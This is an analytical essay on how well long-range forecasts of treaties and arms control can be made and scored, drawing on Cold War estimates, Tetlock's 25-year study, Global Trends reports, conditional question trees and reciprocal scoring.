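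CIA analysts sometimes drew conclusions about weapons from the Soviet economy. In 1986, MacEachin's office objected to an estimate's projection of Soviet strategic forces. Even the low version required spending on these weapons to grow by 11% a year. The Soviet Union had managed 10% in the late 1960s, when its economy was growing more than twice as fast as analysts expected it to grow in the late 1980s. The office concluded that such a buildup would wreck Gorbachev's plans to modernise industry. The final estimate left out this dissent.

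Later papers came closer to forecasting agreements. In July 1987, analysts wrote that Gorbachev was likely to seek arms control agreements before Reagan left office, and he signed the INF Treaty five months later. MacEachin points out that in June 1988 they saw a "good chance" that he would cut defence unilaterally by the end of the decade. These forecasts were useful, but they came more than two years after Gorbachev took power, and the July 1987 paper did not predict that he would get the agreements he sought.

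A forecaster who correctly predicted the Soviet collapse could have been too pessimistic about arms control as a result. According to The National Interest, the CIA's Soviet office worried more about Gorbachev's future than any other part of the intelligence community did. The April 1989 estimate warned that a more orthodox successor would probably avoid unilateral arms control concessions, so an analyst who expected Gorbachev to fall soon had a reason to think a treaty less likely.

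### The test ban, the ozone layer and landmines

Talks on banning nuclear tests began in Geneva in October 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on 5 August 1963. Less than three months before the signing, on 8 May, President Kennedy told reporters that he was not hopeful. The governments had been arguing over how many inspections would be needed to catch secret underground tests. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban that left underground tests out, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text that month.

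In 1959, President Eisenhower had already suggested banning only atmospheric tests, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in 1962. The agreement became possible once Khrushchev was willing to accept one. Kennedy's pessimism was justified if he meant a ban on all tests, because governments didn't sign one until 1996.

Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lasted only nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later recalled that most observers had thought international controls impossible when the talks began. His recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast written at the time, since low expectations make the achievement look greater. Governments had already been discussing the ozone layer since 1982, and in 1985 they had signed a framework convention that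 contained no controls.

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 made ozone depletion seem more urgent, but scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Industry had also changed its position. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), said it would support international limits. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

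The landmine convention took 14 months from proposal to signing. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban, and 122 states signed there in December 1997. A conference in May 1996 had produced only weaker restrictions, and in January 1997 the Clinton administration had chosen to seek a worldwide ban through the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament in Geneva instead. A forecaster who trusted the administration's judgement would have expected little from Ottawa.

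Canada and its partners succeeded by going ahead without the governments that objected. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the speed of the process is weak evidence of how quickly they would have accepted a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia.

### Treaties that stalled

Other efforts began with similar hopes and either failed or remain unfinished:

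- **Fissile material:** In December 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and Pakistan has long blocked talks because a freeze would preserve India's advantage in existing stocks. There was still no treaty text in 2026.
- **Complete test ban:** Negotiations opened in January 1994, and governments began signing the treaty in September 1996. It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine were still missing in 2026, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.
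- **Biological weapons:** Governments began negotiating a protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. The ban still had no verification protocol in 2026.
- **Plastics:** In March 2022, governments set themselves the goal of finishing a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. They missed that deadline and failed again in August 2025, largely over limits on production. They began 2026 without an agreed text and met in February to choose a new chair.

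Negotiators finished the complete nuclear test ban in under three years, faster than the partial ban of 1963, but it was still not in force 30 years later. The partial ban and the Paris Agreement both entered into force within a year of being agreed.

### Why a list of surprises gives no rate

The quick and slow cases above don't provide a base rate, because they are here for being well known or making a useful contrast. A list of ten surprising agreements could come from 20 attempts that each had a 50% chance or from 1,000 that each had a 1% chance. Looking only at the successes creates the forecaster's dilemma, and adding a few famous failures doesn't solve it.

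A better method is to choose a date, list every negotiation under way and follow them all. At the start of 1986, governments were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, strategic arms, missile defence, forces in central Europe, military confidence-building in Europe and chemical weapons. Two of these six negotiations had produced an agreement by the end of 1990, and four had by the end of 1995.

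The same exercise gives a very different result for 2000. Three major arms control efforts on the agenda that year were the fissile material treaty, the biological weapons protocol and START III, a planned successor to the Cold War strategic arms treaties. None produced an agreement in the next ten years. These lists leave out smaller efforts, and relations between the same governments linked the negotiations on each list. But the lists show that even a complete count would depend heavily on the starting date.

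### Signs that came before the quick agreements

In several quick cases, governments removed whatever was blocking the deal. They left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty, separated the INF talks from missile defence and signed the landmine convention without the main objectors. In the stalled cases, a few governments could block an agreement for everyone else. A forecaster can often tell in advance when this is possible, because consensus rules and ratification requirements are public.

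But a forum's decision rules don't fully determine the outcome, partly because negotiators can change forums. The landmine negotiators left one where the major powers had a veto. Supporters of a strong plastics treaty could still try to do the same, though they might then get a treaty without the countries whose production matters most. The CFE Treaty came sooner than expected even though every participating state had to agree, because the Soviet Union changed its position.

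| Agreement | Time from first talks to signature | Public sign of a change | Time from sign to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 4 years 9 months | Khrushchev accepts a ban without underground tests | 1 month |
| INF Treaty | 6 years | Gorbachev formally separates INF from missile defence | 9 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | DuPont supports limits | 12 months |
| Landmine convention | 14 months | Axworthy sets a deadline | 14 months |
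| START I | 9 years 1 month | Soviet Union drops its demand for a link to missile defence | 22 months |
| CFE Treaty | 20 months | Gorbachev announces unilateral troop cuts | 23 months |

These signs are easier to recognise now than they were at the time. In 1982, the American and Soviet INF negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, and both governments rejected it. In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, which never happened. The deadline governments set for a plastics treaty looked much like Axworthy's. A forecaster who treated every such sign as decisive would have predicted many agreements that never came. Even the reliable signs appeared less than two years before signature, too late to help anyone making a ten-year forecast.

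## How accuracy falls over ten and twenty-five years

Very few people have scored political forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The best evidence comes from a small side project of Philip Tetlock's early research on political experts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would become nuclear powers, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022.

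### Questions that gave forecasters a chance

The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They wanted questions that were neither too hard nor too easy, because it would prove little if people failed to name the US president 25 years ahead, or could tell that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. They looked for subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years and where experts already knew some of the causes.

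Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Forecasters in both years gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and prove it with at least one test explosion. The 1997 forecasters also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods.

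India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters had answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries account for five events in 42 questions (12%). Nine of the 40 borders changed (23%).

The table shows mean Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster always gives a probability equal to the share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

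| Question and horizon | Share that changed | Base-rate forecaster | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

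Over all three horizons, proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. Almost all of this gap came from discrimination, since both groups were well calibrated. Border specialists had no advantage, with 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists.

Error grew by about 0.002 a year on nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on border questions. Part of that difference reflects harder questions rather than skill. More borders had changed after 25 years than after five, which raised even the base-rate forecaster's error from 0.09 to 0.17.

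A better comparison uses the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, because this measure doesn't depend on how common the events are. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, report that it fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for proliferation specialists between the 5-year and 25-year horizons. It fell from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others. On border changes it fell from 0.86 to 0.75, so forecasts got worse over the longer horizon but were still clearly better than guessing.

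The border specialists' main weakness was missing changes. Leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%, only 37% of their forecasts about changes that happened were above 50%, compared with 74% for proliferation specialists and 41% for non-specialists. The border specialists' forecasts above 50% were fairly reliable. They were wrong 24% of the time, about as often as those of proliferation specialists (23%).

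### Three countries and a coarse scale

The specialists' success on nuclear questions depends on three countries. On average, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75% chance of proliferating over 25 years, while non-specialists gave them 51 to 54%. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 in response to India's tests that month, so the study covers only about two independent episodes of proliferation. The study's significance test used 126 averages, in which the same country could appear six times. The specialists' advantage may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published significance level of below 0.001 suggests.

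Conditions for forecasting were also poor. Participants classified themselves as specialists and spent roughly one minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to round any probability closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance gave the same answer as one who thought it was practically impossible. For unlikely treaties, a scale like this would hide most of the differences between forecasters' estimates.

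Another problem is that the scores depend on the one course history happened to take. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated them as if Iran had become a nuclear power, and the specialists' lead grew slightly because they had rated that outcome a little more likely than the others had. But in 1997 the specialists gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. If such weapons had been used, the specialists would have scored worse on that question, with an average of 0.85 against 0.73.

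The researchers also extended the trend beyond 25 years. On their curve, just after year 50, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50%. This is little more than a guess, because they fitted a curve with two adjustable parameters to results from only three horizons.

### Is a treaty more like a bomb or a border?

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Building a bomb requires certain materials and skills, whereas borders change in many ways, and a specialist on Sudan may know little about the Caucasus. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (Poast, 2023) adds that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss important facts.

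Treaties seem more like border changes than nuclear proliferation. A weapons programme takes years and leaves traces such as reactors and enrichment plants, and one government can complete it alone. A treaty needs at least two governments, and a change of leader can make one possible within months. The border questions also included changes made by negotiation. Some later stages of an agreement are more like proliferation, because a forecaster can follow the dismantling of missiles or count the ratifications still missing.

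Many treaties, though, change too quickly to count as slow-moving by the study's standard. Washington and Moscow signed strategic arms agreements often enough to imply a 67% chance of one per decade. Laplace's rule gives even a first such agreement that includes China about a 31% chance over 25 years, above the study's 25% limit.

If the border results carried over to treaties, ten-year forecasts would still be useful. Over ten years, border specialists gave an average probability of 37% to changes that happened and 6% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 46% and 7%. However, the researchers had picked disputes that a newspaper reader could already see or imagine in 1997. The closest equivalent would be treaties already under discussion, and few people in 1981 could have included the 1991 nuclear cuts among them.

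### How a yearly chance adds up

Long forecasts also require some arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. If an event has the same chance f every year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

With a 1% yearly chance, this gives 10% over ten years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century.

One common mistake is to add yearly chances, so that an event with a 1% chance each year seems certain after 100 years. The opposite mistake is to average them and say 1% however long the period is. A milder version of the second mistake is to raise the short-term estimate too little. For example, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25, but someone reluctant to move away from 20% might say 25% and 30%.

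Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' 10- and 25-year forecasts with these rules. The forecasts differed from the compounding formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. Most forecasters whose five-year forecast was at least 10% gave longer-range forecasts lower than the formula implied. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Raising a forecast too little for longer periods can sometimes help, because a forecaster who started too high may end up near the right answer.

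Compounding can also mislead people who do it correctly, because they rarely know the yearly chance. Suppose a forecaster thinks a treaty's yearly chance is equally likely to be 1%, if the governments' aims are nearly incompatible, or 10%, if they aren't. The average is 5.5%, which compounds to 76% over 25 years. But compounding 1% and 10% separately gives 22% and 93%, which average only 58%. Each year without a treaty makes it more likely that the yearly chance is 1%. Anyone who turns a one-year treaty forecast into a ten-year forecast should therefore usually choose a somewhat lower figure than compounding gives, unless there is reason to expect conditions to improve.

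### The Global Trends reports

Governments have also made long-range forecasts, mostly in words rather than numbers. From 1997 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, published a Global Trends report every four or five years, most covering the next 15 to 20 years. *Alternative Worlds*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the reports' stated aim as providing "a framework for thinking about the future", which is less ambitious than predicting events.

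Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes their observation that the series' predictions ranged from the specific to the very general. A specific one, from 1997, was that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. It was right, because the United States invaded and removed him in 2003.

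The Washington Times (2012) considered terrorism the biggest miss in the edition for 2015. That edition appeared months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and predicted attacks on American military and diplomatic sites abroad. Horowitz told the newspaper that the forecasters had seen the trend but lacked the imagination to see where it might lead. *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) reports that James Wirtz and Roger George later examined the edition for 2025 and identified several analytical biases.

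None of this shows how well the series did on diplomacy. The table below takes ten statements about peace, agreements and cooperation between states from four editions, leaving out technology, population and terrorism. A statement is "too vague" if people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true. The last three statements come from *Düstere Prognose für die Weltlage*, Wiener Zeitung's report on the 2017 edition.

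| Edition | Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2010 | North Korea will be transformed and military tension on the peninsula will end | Wrong | North Korea tested nuclear weapons and shelled a South Korean island |
| For 2015 | Prospects for arms control between major powers are dim | Too vague | Washington and Moscow signed two treaties, one of them very short |
| For 2015 | Arms control will mainly extend or adapt existing treaties, such as through START III or a biological weapons protocol | Too vague | Both examples failed, but "mainly" has no measure |
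| For 2015 | The Kyoto Protocol is unlikely to enter into force soon or without major changes | Too vague | It did so in 2005, and "soon" has no date |
| For 2015 | Israel will have a cold peace with its neighbours | Wrong | It had no peace treaty with Syria or Lebanon |
| For 2015 | There will be a Palestinian state | Too vague | Many governments recognised one, but Israel still occupied the territory |
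| For 2025 | Korea will probably be unified, at least as a confederation | Wrong | It remained two hostile states |
| 2017 | Tension within and between states will grow over five years | Right | Examples include the US–China trade war and Russia's build-up near Ukraine |
| 2017 | International cooperation will become much harder | Too vague | No measure or date |
| 2017 | The United States will soon lose its leading role | Too vague | No measure or date |

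Only one of the ten forecasts was right, and it was an easy one. The table covers a few prominent statements, not every forecast in the series, so we can't use it to calculate an accuracy rate for the series. It does show that much of the series can't be scored. In two of the three clear errors, analysts expected an end to the division of Korea, which has outlasted the Cold War by decades.

The word "probably" in one of the Korean forecasts is vague too. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* reports a survey of NATO analysts in which one took "probable" to mean 30% and another took it to mean 80%. Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to use explicit, testable probabilities. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street's *the truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, they admitted that this would take "extraordinary organizational patience" because the scoring could last decades.

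The series ended before anyone could try this. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would cut her office by more than 40%. It closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports. ODNI's fact sheet says her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and found that it broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda, but gives no examples from the draft. A critical column, *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and more migration. Those forecasts may have been useful to planners, but they can't be proved wrong without a probability or a date.

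Gabbard also told IARPA, which had funded the forecasting tournaments, to concentrate on near-term problems. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) mainly covers the following year. Some long-range work continues outside government. For the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists answered questions about the next ten years.

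### Why it is hard to score old forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to rely on its own long-range forecasts. In a review for the organisation, Luke Muehlhauser looked for other long-range forecasts to score. He found plenty but could learn very little from them.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on how a city is defined, and the available sources didn't cover exactly that year.

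Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so Muehlhauser couldn't check their calibration. He usually had no simple benchmark to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether the correct ones had been hard to make. The people who ran or funded even the best-known exercises he found had apparently never scored them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Open Philanthropy then paid researchers for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but that study also had problems. It treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen, which produced some odd verdicts.

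Treaty forecasts would face most of these difficulties. A treaty's signature is easier to check than "general immunization", but a question written today about a 2036 agreement might name an institution that no longer exists, or fail to cover the kind of deal that governments eventually make. The disputes over the wording of ceasefire and Iran contracts arose within months, and people writing ten-year questions have much more to anticipate.

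### Are ten-year forecasts only opinions?

Sceptics argue that such forecasts are opinions, and that putting a number on them makes them look more scientific without adding evidence. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain can draw on records of many similar days and quickly learn from mistakes. Someone who gives a treaty a 30% chance by 2036 may have no comparable cases, won't learn the outcome for years and may never be scored. Sceptics also think that small events can completely change the course of politics, so knowing the present situation well helps little in forecasting more than a few years ahead.

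Tetlock himself was close to this view in 2015, when he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. They added that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier research had declined towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the published figures and found the decline smaller than he had assumed.

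The 25-year study is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim. Its forecasters gave hurried, rounded answers and received no feedback, yet their answers still separated events from non-events decades later. The study doesn't refute a more moderate sceptic, who would point out that expertise on borders gave specialists no advantage and that the researchers picked subjects likely to show some skill.

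The opposing camp, whom Tetlock and colleagues call "meliorists", believe that some long-range questions are predictable and that forecasters can get better at them. The researchers complain that both camps can explain away almost any result, and propose that each state in advance what it expects. In their example, sceptics predict that beyond five years specialists will have an advantage of zero, give or take 0.1, while meliorists predict 0.2, give or take 0.15. The unit is the standard deviation of the gap between the two groups' scores. Proliferation specialists had an advantage of 0.4.

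If these margins described normal distributions and 0.4 were an exact measurement, the result would favour the meliorists by about 800 to 1. But the study had only three proliferating countries. If chance could easily have moved the measured advantage by 0.25 in either direction, the odds would fall to about 2 to 1, and the border specialists' failure would be slight evidence against the meliorists. A reasonable reader could therefore remain undecided.

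A better test would let each camp choose hard questions for the other, offer a finer probability scale and include subjects that change faster than borders. The researchers have raised the idea of a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. Its ten-year forecasts could be checked in 2034 and its 25-year forecasts in 2049.

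## Question trees and near-term proxies for distant treaties

A forecaster who gives a treaty a 15% chance by 2036 may have to wait ten years to find out whether it happens. In the meantime, they can predict earlier events that would make the treaty more or less likely, such as the opening of formal talks. A question about one of these events is called a proxy question, and a conditional question tree links several such questions to the distant outcome.

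### Building a tree

The first step is to choose the distant outcome and word it so that somebody can resolve it. Forecasters then propose earlier events, or precursors. They estimate how likely each precursor is and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. They keep the precursors that would change the outcome's probability most, after allowing for how likely each precursor is. The tree has to stay small because every added yes-or-no event doubles the number of combinations, from 16 with four events to 1,024 with ten.

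Suppose the forecaster gives formal talks a 20% chance of opening by 2029, and gives the treaty a 45% chance if they open and a 7.5% chance if they don't. The table applies these probabilities to 100 imagined futures.

| | Treaty by 2036 | No treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks open by 2029 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Talks don't open | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The numbers are coherent because the nine treaties with talks and the six without add up to the original 15%. If the forecaster had said 80% instead of 45%, 16 futures would have both talks and a treaty, more than the 15 that have a treaty at all.

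Value of information measures how much forecasters expect to learn from a precursor. It starts from the uncertainty in a probability x, measured in bits:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0 or 100%. If the precursor has probability q, and the treaty's probability is p now, p₁ with the precursor and p₀ without it, the expected gain is

H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

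In the example, uncertainty is now 0.61 bits. It would be 0.99 bits if talks open and 0.38 if they don't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.51. The expected gain is about 0.10 bits, or 17% of the original uncertainty. If talks open, the forecaster would be less certain than before, because the probability of a treaty would rise from 15% to 45%, which is closer to 50%. The gain comes from the more likely case, in which talks don't open and a treaty becomes very unlikely.

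### The Conditional Trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock, tested this method on the risk of human extinction from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defined the distant outcome as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance and would significantly change their estimate of the risk.

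The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. After a quick first round of ratings, they compared 13 of these with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eight superforecasters gave the probabilities needed to calculate each question's value of information. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

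The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions. The same superforecasters had taken part in the first round, which helped decide which of those questions to keep, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. People who write questions for platforms also aren't usually trying to inform a forecast about 2100.

Even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The top question for superforecasters removed 6.3% of it on average, so the talks in the treaty example, at 17%, would be an exceptionally good precursor. The averages also depended on one or two people. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money. It removed 3.6% of the uncertainty on average, but 25% for one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction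 from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The others thought the event more likely but would have changed their estimates much less.

The study also surveyed 11 experts, each of whom rated a few of the questions. On average, they expected the answer to a question for 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with only 0.6% for a question for 2030. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a related project, reports a similarly discouraging result. One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't.

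These scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, so a precursor can score well because forecasters share a mistaken theory about what leads to a treaty. Many participants also struggled with the task and at first gave incoherent conditional forecasts, like the 80% in the example above.

### What an early answer tests

If talks open by 2029, the forecaster's 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, and if they don't, it gets 0.04. Neither score tests the forecaster's estimates that a treaty has a 45% chance if talks open and a 7.5% chance if they don't. A second forecaster might also give talks a 20% chance but think them irrelevant, and so give the treaty a 15% chance either way. Both forecasters would get the same score in 2029, although they disagree about whether talks make a treaty more likely.

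The treaty's outcome in 2036 will test only one of the two conditional forecasts. There is an 80% chance that talks won't open, in which case the 45% forecast can never be tested. The extinction question will take far longer to resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the study, is due to end in July 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again after 2030 to see whether they changed their estimates as they had predicted. This would usefully show whether people follow their own trees, but they could do so even if the trees were bad.

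Past treaties are a better test of the links. Of the nine arms control efforts on the agendas of 1986 and 2000, four (44%) produced an agreement within ten years, close to the 45% in the example. But all four were on the 1986 agenda, so the average hides a large difference between periods. A full test would also need the rate for comparable disputes that were not on any agenda, because the forecaster claims that talks make a difference.

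Some precursors to a treaty happen often enough that forecasts about them can be tested early. Governments open talks, appoint negotiators and exchange drafts many times in a decade. A forecaster can predict how often talks lead to a draft within two years and start checking those predictions long before 2036. Only predictions about whether a draft leads to the treaty have to be checked later.

Researchers can also combine many trees. If 100 independent trees had the same probabilities as the example, talks would open in about 20. The forecaster's 45% implies about nine treaties among those 20, while a forecaster who thought talks irrelevant would expect three. If researchers counted six or more treaties as support for the 45% and fewer as support for the other forecast, they would be wrong about 6% of the time, whichever forecaster was right. However, 100 independent treaties would be difficult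 to find.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a large set of short-term questions. Eight language models each proposed one precursor, due to resolve within a 30-day window, for each of 293 Polymarket questions. The researchers compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after each precursor resolved. They point out that a single link can't be scored this way, because only one branch happens, but that the average over many precursors estimates their value of information.

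The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random time within the window would have averaged 0.007, and picking the largest price movement in hindsight 0.129. Five of the eight models did not do significantly better than random timing. The 0.10 bits claimed for talks in the treaty example is more than six times the best model's average. The two aren't directly comparable, because a month is much shorter than the years before a treaty, but the gap is a reason to doubt large claims about a single precursor. Prices are also an imperfect test, because they react to unrelated news and will move even when traders share a mistaken view of what a precursor means.

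### Question clusters

A question tree starts from one outcome, whereas Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose starting from several possible futures. Planners write scenarios, such as a return to arms control or an open arms race. They then write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest which future is approaching, and forecasters estimate the probability of each answer. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, describes the clusters as groups of testable hypotheses. *Integrated strategic forecasting* presents a later version of the method from RAND and Metaculus, which prioritizes factors that are both important and uncertain.

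The evidence for using clusters of short-term questions to forecast distant outcomes is mostly indirect. Tournaments have shown that good forecasters can answer such questions, but the tournaments didn't test whether the answers help predict the distant outcome.

Encouraging answers to a cluster of questions can be much weaker evidence than they seem when the questions overlap. Suppose a return to arms control has a 15% chance, and each of five signs is twice as likely to appear if that return happens as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent and all five appear, the probability rises to 85%. If all five result from one friendly summit, they count as one sign, and the probability should rise only to 26%.

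### Scoring forecasters by each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group and gets a better score for coming closer to it. If forecasters expect the other group to be accurate, they should predict the same answer they believe is right.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in a 2021 preprint, *Reciprocal Scoring*, using ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all with answers due within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both beat the lottery group. On a second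 measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

The researchers then asked two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how various US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but teams can agree closely because they share the same mistake. In August 2020, their combined median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000.

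Reciprocal scoring can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who all submit zero because each expects the others to. They argue that one person known to work hard would prevent this, since the others would have to match that person's answer. The temptation to skip the work is strong with treaties, because "no agreement" is an obvious answer for forecasters to expect from each other. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

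Private information is a bigger problem for treaties. A forecaster who learns that a delegation has secretly dropped a demand will lose points for using that information if the other group doesn't have it. The researchers propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That works for an obscure article, but diplomatic secrets are harder to find. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the fact 61% of the time.

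### Choosing people by their short-range record

Another approach is to find out who forecasts well over a year or two and trust their longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute could partly check this with a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

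By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' short-term accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about long-term risk. Choosing the most accurate participants would therefore not have settled the disagreement about that risk. It could still have removed some poor forecasters, but nobody will know for decades whether the accurate ones were also better at long-range questions.

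Simple rules, such as extending existing trends, also did well in the tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Treaty questions have the same weakness. Two forecasters who both give a treaty a 1% chance next year could have identical records on one-year questions but disagree about the next ten years. One expects relations to stay as they are and gives the treaty 10% over that period, while the other expects a new generation of leaders and gives it 40%.

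### Links that aren't causes

The forecast chance of a treaty may be 45% with talks and 7.5% without because governments open talks mainly when they already want an agreement. If this explained the whole difference, a mediator who persuaded two unwilling governments to meet would leave the chance of a treaty at 7.5%. A government therefore can't conclude from these forecasts that arranging talks would make the treaty six times as likely.

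Karger and colleagues describe the same mistake using mask mandates. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the right question for a mediator, but no event can resolve it, since we never see the same world with and without the policy. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, which is reasonable when the aim is only to forecast.

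### Precursors that governments can meet cheaply

Even a precursor that predicted treaties in the past can become unreliable once governments have a reason to produce it for its own sake. In the worked example, talks open in 60% of futures with a treaty (nine of 15) and in 13% of those without one (11 of 85). Suppose the precursor is instead a "strategic dialogue", which reluctant governments also like to announce because it brings good publicity and commits them to nothing. If it takes place in 42 of the 85 futures without a treaty, it is almost useless as a sign of one. The table compares it with a much more demanding precursor, with the chance of a treaty at 15% in every row.

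| Precursor | Chance of precursor | Treaty if it happens | Treaty if it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks | 20% | 45% | 7.5% | 0.10 bits |
| Strategic dialogue | 51% | 18% | 12% | 0.004 bits |
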